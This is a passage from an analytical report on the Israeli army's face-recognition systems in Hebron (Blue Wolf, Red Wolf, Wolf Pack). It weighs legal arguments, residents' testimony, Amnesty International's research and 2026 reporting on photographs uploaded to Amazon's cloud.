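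The army could introduce Blue Wolf in Hebron without approval from any legislature elected by Palestinians. A former soldier involved in the surveillance there and four residents told the Post that nobody had notified the population. The former intelligence soldier who spoke to the newspaper compared the situation with Israel, saying she "wouldn't feel comfortable if they used it in the mall" in her hometown.

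Outside supervision of the army's biometric data was weak even where the data belonged to Israelis. Between August 2021 and April 2022, state auditors examined the fingerprints and dental photographs that the army takes from conscripts to identify the dead. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Management of Biometric Information in the IDF and its Cyber Protection* (2022) found that the army had not updated its privacy directives since 1996. Nobody had tested the security of the identification systems since they were created in 2005 and 2006, and the Privacy Protection Authority had not audited the army's databases.

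In 2021 the army and the authority began drawing up a plan to improve matters. The audit did not cover Blue Wolf, so it is not direct evidence of how the army protects Palestinians' photographs, but it makes it harder to assume that a civilian regulator was checking this.

### Occupation law and the right to privacy

International law gives an occupying army considerable security powers. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require it to maintain public order and safety, and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows "measures of control and security" that the war makes necessary. The Red Cross's 1958 commentary on the convention lists police registration and compulsory identity cards among the milder measures. Israel disputes that the convention formally applies to the West Bank, but says it observes its humanitarian provisions.

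The identity card is probably the army's best legal precedent, since Blue Wolf also links a face to an identity number. But a soldier has to ask to see a card, whereas a camera can scan a face without the person knowing. The convention also requires respect for people's honour and family rights, which gives private life some protection but is much vaguer than a right to privacy.

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel ratified in 1991, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Israel maintains that the covenant does not bind it in the West Bank. The covenant commits a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and Israel reads this as excluding land outside its own territory. It also argues that the law of armed conflict applies in the West Bank instead of human rights law.

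The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected both arguments in its 2004 advisory opinion on the separation barrier. The judges held that the covenant covers a state's acts wherever the state exercises jurisdiction, including abroad. They also held that it still applies during armed conflict, except for articles a state has formally suspended. Israel had suspended only Article 9, on liberty and detention, so Article 17 remains in force.

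In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the court reaffirmed that the covenant applies and found Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory unlawful. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the court did not rule on face recognition in this one or the earlier one.

The disagreement over the covenant may matter less than it appears, because the army would have to justify Blue Wolf under either treaty. Article 17 of the covenant would require it to show that photographing people was lawful and not arbitrary, which includes being proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Geneva Convention would require it to show that doing so was necessary. Looking up a man on a wanted list passes either test fairly easily. An order to photograph any ten people is much harder to justify, because the commander who gives it has no suspicion about any of them. The army could argue that identification works only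 once nearly everyone is in the database, but it did not say this to the Post or AFP.

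## Residents' accounts, Amnesty's field research and later documents

### Cameras on the roof, phones in the street

The Hebron residents who spoke to the Washington Post in 2021 complained mostly about fixed cameras, not soldiers' phones. Yaser Abu Markhyah, a 49-year-old father of four, lived near the Tomb of the Patriarchs, where there was a camera about every 90 metres, some on the roofs of homes. He said he no longer let his children play in front of the house and that relatives from less closely watched neighbourhoods avoided visiting.

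A few months earlier, he said, his six-year-old daughter had dropped a teaspoon from the family's roof deck. The street looked empty, but soldiers soon came to the house and told him he would be cited for throwing stones. The army could have detected this with a motion sensor or a soldier watching a screen, without facial recognition. It has boasted that its equipment in Hebron detects any movement or unfamiliar noise, which makes his account plausible, though he is the only source for it.

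His neighbour Issa Amro, who runs the activist group Friends of Hebron, pointed to several empty houses on the block and said families had left because of restrictions and surveillance. He believes Israel wants Palestinians to leave so that more settlers can move in. The effect of the cameras is hard to separate from that of the checkpoints and closed roads the same families lived with.

The evidence that cameras film inside homes is stronger because it comes from both a former soldier and a Palestinian resident. The former soldier told the Washington Post that Hebron's camera network could sometimes see into private homes. Hamad, who lives in Tel Rumeida, a neighbourhood of H2, told Amnesty International in May 2022 that cameras turned and filmed through windows and doors. Residents there cover their windows.

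An activist with the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements gave the clearest Palestinian account of a phone scan. He told Amnesty International that he was guiding a solidarity tour on 11 June 2022 when a soldier began talking to the visitors. He said the soldier then scanned his face with a phone, bound him with plastic handcuffs, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. According to the activist, soldiers' behaviour changes suddenly after a scan "because they see all the information".

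He could not know what the soldier saw. The Civil Administration lieutenant had said the app showed only permits and restrictions, but a signal to detain the man would have been enough to change the soldier's manner. The activist also said the army barred about ten members of his group from the area, and soldiers threw out any they recognised.

On 3 September 2021, B'Tselem filmed soldiers who had entered a residential building in Hebron and made a family, including children, line up outside to be photographed. Amnesty International says that such raids continued although the head of Central Command had ordered an end to them. It links the practice to Blue Wolf, but a line-up alone does not show which app or camera the soldiers were using.

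### How Amnesty International did its research

Amnesty International published *Automated Apartheid* in May 2023. Its researchers had visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people. Only seven of them were based in Hebron, and the rest were in East Jerusalem, where the Israeli police run a separate face recognition system called Mabat 2000. Amnesty's account of the army's side depended on testimony from Breaking the Silence, including that of a commander and two officers.

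In East Jerusalem, the researchers surveyed ten square kilometres on foot with a 360-degree camera. They considered this too dangerous for staff in Hebron, so they photographed selected equipment there with their phones. They also verified 15 videos, all filmed in East Jerusalem, of detentions in which Israeli forces appeared to be using surveillance technology. As a result, they documented one Hebron checkpoint in detail but could not determine how many of the city's cameras recognise faces.

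Amnesty International decided from the start not to approach Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and the danger to its researchers. It wrote to the Israeli government only on 19 April 2023, about two weeks before publication, and received no reply in time. As a result, no official had confirmed or disputed any technical detail before the report came out.

Amnesty International could not establish which companies supply the face recognition software, but it found cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security in East Jerusalem. TKH replied that it had not dealt with its Israeli distributor since August 2019 and had no direct business with Israel's security forces.

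### Red Wolf at Checkpoint 56

Checkpoint 56, on Shuhada Street, separates Tel Rumeida from H1. Many residents have to pass through it to reach work, school, relatives or a doctor. Amnesty International's researchers saw two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. They did not see the soldiers' computer, so their description of what happens on it comes from testimony.

The fullest testimony is from the soldier who told Breaking the Silence about operating Red Wolf. About ten cameras inside the checkpoint photograph each person who enters. The software compares the person's face with those on file, and the soldier's computer displays it. If the software recognizes the person, the screen turns green before they show any document. Otherwise the soldier takes their identity card and enters it into the system. After a security check, the soldier presses a button to release the turnstile.

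Red Wolf uses the same three colours as Blue Wolf, but yellow has a different meaning.

| Colour | Red Wolf, according to the soldier who ran it | Blue Wolf, according to the Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Let the person through after a security check | Let the person pass |
| Yellow | Person not identified: phone the district liaison office for instructions | Detain |
| Red | Lock the turnstile and have the person arrested | Arrest immediately |

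The soldier had seen almost nothing but green. He attributed yellow to a computer bug and said a red alert had never happened, because wanted people knew other ways through. If his experience was typical, Red Wolf mostly photographed people the army was not looking for. Making wanted people take a longer route may have some security value, but he did not mention it as a purpose.

According to Amnesty International, Red Wolf automatically enrols any face it does not recognise, without the person's knowledge or consent. The soldier's account suggests that enrolment is only partly automatic. He said the cameras photograph everyone, but soldiers add the identity numbers by hand, which he called teaching the system.

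Amnesty International describes the same work as training and optimising the algorithm, which may overstate what soldiers do. Face recognition software does not usually have to be retrained to recognise one more person, because it only needs a labelled picture to compare with. More pictures of the same face, taken from different angles, make a match more likely.

Accounts differ on what happens to people the system does not recognise. Amnesty International's full report says the system "may deny them entry", while its press release says anyone without a record "will be denied passage" (Amnesty International, 2023). The soldier's testimony contradicts the press release. He said that people the computer did not recognise could still show a card, and that he turned back those who had none.

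But Eyad, a resident of H2 for 13 years, told Amnesty International that soldiers could simply say a resident's name was not in the database and refuse to let them go home. The rules may have tightened after the soldier's service, or soldiers may have applied them differently.

Both men describe a soldier making or announcing the decision. Amnesty International suggests that the system could make it without human intervention. Its evidence is that five people suspected that facial recognition determined whether they could pass, but people at a turnstile can't easily tell. The account of the soldier with the button is better evidence, at least for the period when he served.

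Residents are much better witnesses to being recognised. Safaa, a single mother in Tel Rumeida, said soldiers told her who she was before she showed any papers, and Hamad had also passed without showing his. Two activists said people used to rely on bored soldiers who half recognised them and let them through. Now residents never know whether a person or a computer will check them. Eyad said he felt each time he approached the checkpoint that he would not get across.

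Several residents and aid workers also described compulsory registration. In 2019, they said, soldiers expelled non-residents from the area, including relatives staying with families. The soldiers then summoned residents to Checkpoint 56 and took several pictures of each. People who refused lost access to their homes, and the army later registered them without their knowledge. Ahmed, a former humanitarian worker, pointed out that the authorities already had residents' biometric records from their identity cards. The army probably wanted fresh pictures because several recent ones work better than one old one.

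### The link to Wolf Pack, and the starting date

Amnesty International sees a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf is connected to Wolf Pack and to the pictures taken with Blue Wolf. It reasons that these appear to be the army's main up-to-date sources on Palestinians, and that Red Wolf brings up similar information. Later in the same report, it states as fact that Red Wolf takes data from both and sends data back.

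The evidence supports only the more cautious wording. Red Wolf is supposed to flag wanted people, so it must have a source for their names, but that source could be a separate list. Amnesty International cites its interview with a Breaking the Silence staff member for this passage but does not quote him on the connection. The sergeant who used Blue Wolf before arrests implied that pictures from checkpoint cameras reach soldiers' phones, which would connect Red Wolf to Blue Wolf but not necessarily to the larger database.

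Red Wolf existed before 2022, although Amnesty International's witnesses described it as a new system that year. The same sergeant, speaking to Breaking the Silence about service in Hebron in 2020, explained Blue Wolf by comparing it to Red Wolf, "the computer system". Amnesty International also dates the checkpoint operator's testimony to 2020. It cites reports by B'Tselem and OCHA of face recognition at Hebron checkpoints in 2019, though these do not mention Red Wolf by name.

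In 2021, residents told Dwoskin that soldiers had begun recognising them only months earlier, she recalled on WNYC Studios. They may have noticed the cameras' purpose late, once soldiers had matched enough faces.

### The finding of apartheid

In international law, apartheid is an institutionalised regime in which one racial group dominates and systematically oppresses another. Amnesty International concluded in February 2022 that Israel's treatment of Palestinians met this definition. It counts Jewish Israelis and Palestinians as racial groups because it interprets the law as defining such groups by how the alleged perpetrators identify people. Its 2023 report argues that face recognition helps to maintain the regime.

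Amnesty first argues that the system treats Palestinians unequally. They are the only residents of H2 who have to use the checkpoints, since settlers use different roads, and the databases contain only Palestinians. The checks also restrict access to work, education and health care, and the army applies them to all Palestinians there, year after year, rather than in response to a particular threat.

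Amnesty International rejects the security justification. It accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but says Israel has pursued them in a grossly disproportionate and discriminatory way. It says the army watches Palestinians in H2 for the sake of settlers whose presence is illegal, so the settlers' security cannot justify the surveillance. It also argues that the surveillance helps make life so unbearable that Palestinians leave areas Israel wants.

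The argument is weakest on the settlers. Even if a settlement is illegal, its inhabitants are still entitled to protection from stabbings, and Amnesty International itself mentions a wave of actual and alleged stabbings in 2015. The army would still have to explain why protecting about 800 settlers requires photographing more than 30,000 Palestinians.

The main disagreement is about intent. The law of occupation allows an army to treat the occupied population differently from citizens of its own country. Amnesty International acknowledges this but says it does not apply when the purpose is to maintain apartheid. Seven interviews in Hebron cannot establish that purpose, so the apartheid finding depends on the much broader case in Amnesty's 2022 report. Someone who rejects that case could accept everything the residents said about Checkpoint 56 and still consider the surveillance there a harsh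 security measure. The finding of discrimination is easier to defend because it rests largely on who has to pass through the cameras.

Some of the restrictions on residents are older than the technology. Ahmed showed the researchers the point on his street beyond which Palestinians do not go. According to OCHA, the detour around the closed stretch turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into one of about three kilometres. Cameras make it riskier to ignore the limit, but the road would still be closed without them.

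After the report came out, the army told the New York Times that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while making significant efforts to limit the harm to Palestinians' routine, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The army would not discuss facial recognition. Israel denies all accusations of apartheid and says it needs the technology to keep its citizens safe. Amro complained that the army did not seem to use the same technology to identify Israeli extremists who attacked Palestinians, which the army's statement did not address.

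### Rolling Stone and the Amazon upload

On 16 November 2026 Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian, from leaked documents and interviews with military sources, that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the photographs went to a data centre near Tel Aviv in the early months of the Gaza war. An army department called Rolling Stone, which keeps an extensive collection of photographs of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, uploaded them. In early 2024 the department told Amazon that it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis software, for a face recognition project.

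According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the army photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but it is unclear whether the uploaded pictures came from there. The Jerusalem Post does not break down the figure between Gaza and the West Bank. The figure counts photographs, and one person may appear in many of them.

Ynet noted that the Guardian did not publish the documents, so outsiders cannot check them. When the Jerusalem Post asked about the report, the army said it would not discuss its operational contracts. Amazon's cloud business told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers and would not discuss customers without their consent. It denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. Neither the army nor Amazon denied the upload in the replies the Jerusalem Post printed.

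Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, objected that the Guardian had not reported whether the army treated a match as a lead to verify or as sufficient grounds for detention. He writes for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, and had used Rekognition to help identify three of the 7 October attackers. Rekognition's users decide which similarity scores count as an identification. Amazon advises public-safety users to set a threshold of at least 99 per cent and to have a person check the results.

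The objection is fair, and it matters because the collection is so large. At the illustrative rate of one false match per million comparisons, each search of 3.5 million photographs would produce three or four false matches. A careful analyst could discard them, but a soldier told to detain anyone the software matched could not. This gap in the evidence leaves open whether the army used the software carefully.

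Truzman also pointed out that the Guardian's examples of civilians wrongly identified in Gaza concerned software from another company, Corsight, which the army had used alongside Google Photos. Those examples are therefore not evidence about Rekognition's accuracy. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the army had used Rekognition to identify both hostages and suspected terrorists, but Truzman read the Guardian as naming Rekognition only for the hostages and referring to face recognition in general for the suspects.

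The story matters for the West Bank mainly because the department is named, according to Ynet, after a widely used army system that serves as a central database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Prologue for Living Emergency*, from a book published by Stanford University Press, describes an earlier encounter with the system, in which a Palestinian named Issa could not get a new magnetic card because the police still listed him as a security risk. A secretary at police headquarters explained that only two clerks were entering updates on closed cases into "the Rolling Stone database".

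Wolf Pack, also a large army database on West Bank Palestinians, seems similar to Rolling Stone. It could be part of Rolling Stone, a newer name for some of the same records, or a separate system that copies from it. But the Washington Post did not mention Rolling Stone, the Jerusalem Post does not mention Wolf Pack, and so far no document or witness links the uploaded photographs to Wolf Pack.

### Blue Wolf after 2022

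The scan of the tour guide in June 2022 is the latest dated use of a face-scanning phone app that a Palestinian has described in detail. In February 2023 the same activist told Amnesty International that every soldier had the technology. He spoke in the present tense and from daily experience, though "every soldier" is surely an exaggeration.

There is less evidence for later years. The New Arab reported in 2024 that Israel had introduced new biometric checks at crossings out of the West Bank and required permit holders to undergo them when returning too. These checks are part of the permit system and do not show whether patrols still use Blue Wolf.

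In its account of the Amazon upload, the Jerusalem Post repeated the Guardian's statement that soldiers in the West Bank use special smartphone apps to collect images and that Palestinians there routinely have their faces scanned at checkpoints. This is the best recent evidence, because the Guardian's reporters had military sources. But it is background to a story about Gaza, and the Jerusalem Post does not name the apps or say when anyone last saw one in use.

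Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, writes that soldiers use Blue Wolf at West Bank checkpoints. She cites an article from April 2024, so the passage is weak evidence that soldiers still used it in 2026. The army probably still uses Blue Wolf or a successor, since it had spent years filling the database and has not announced an end to the programme. No first-hand account of a Blue Wolf scan in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.
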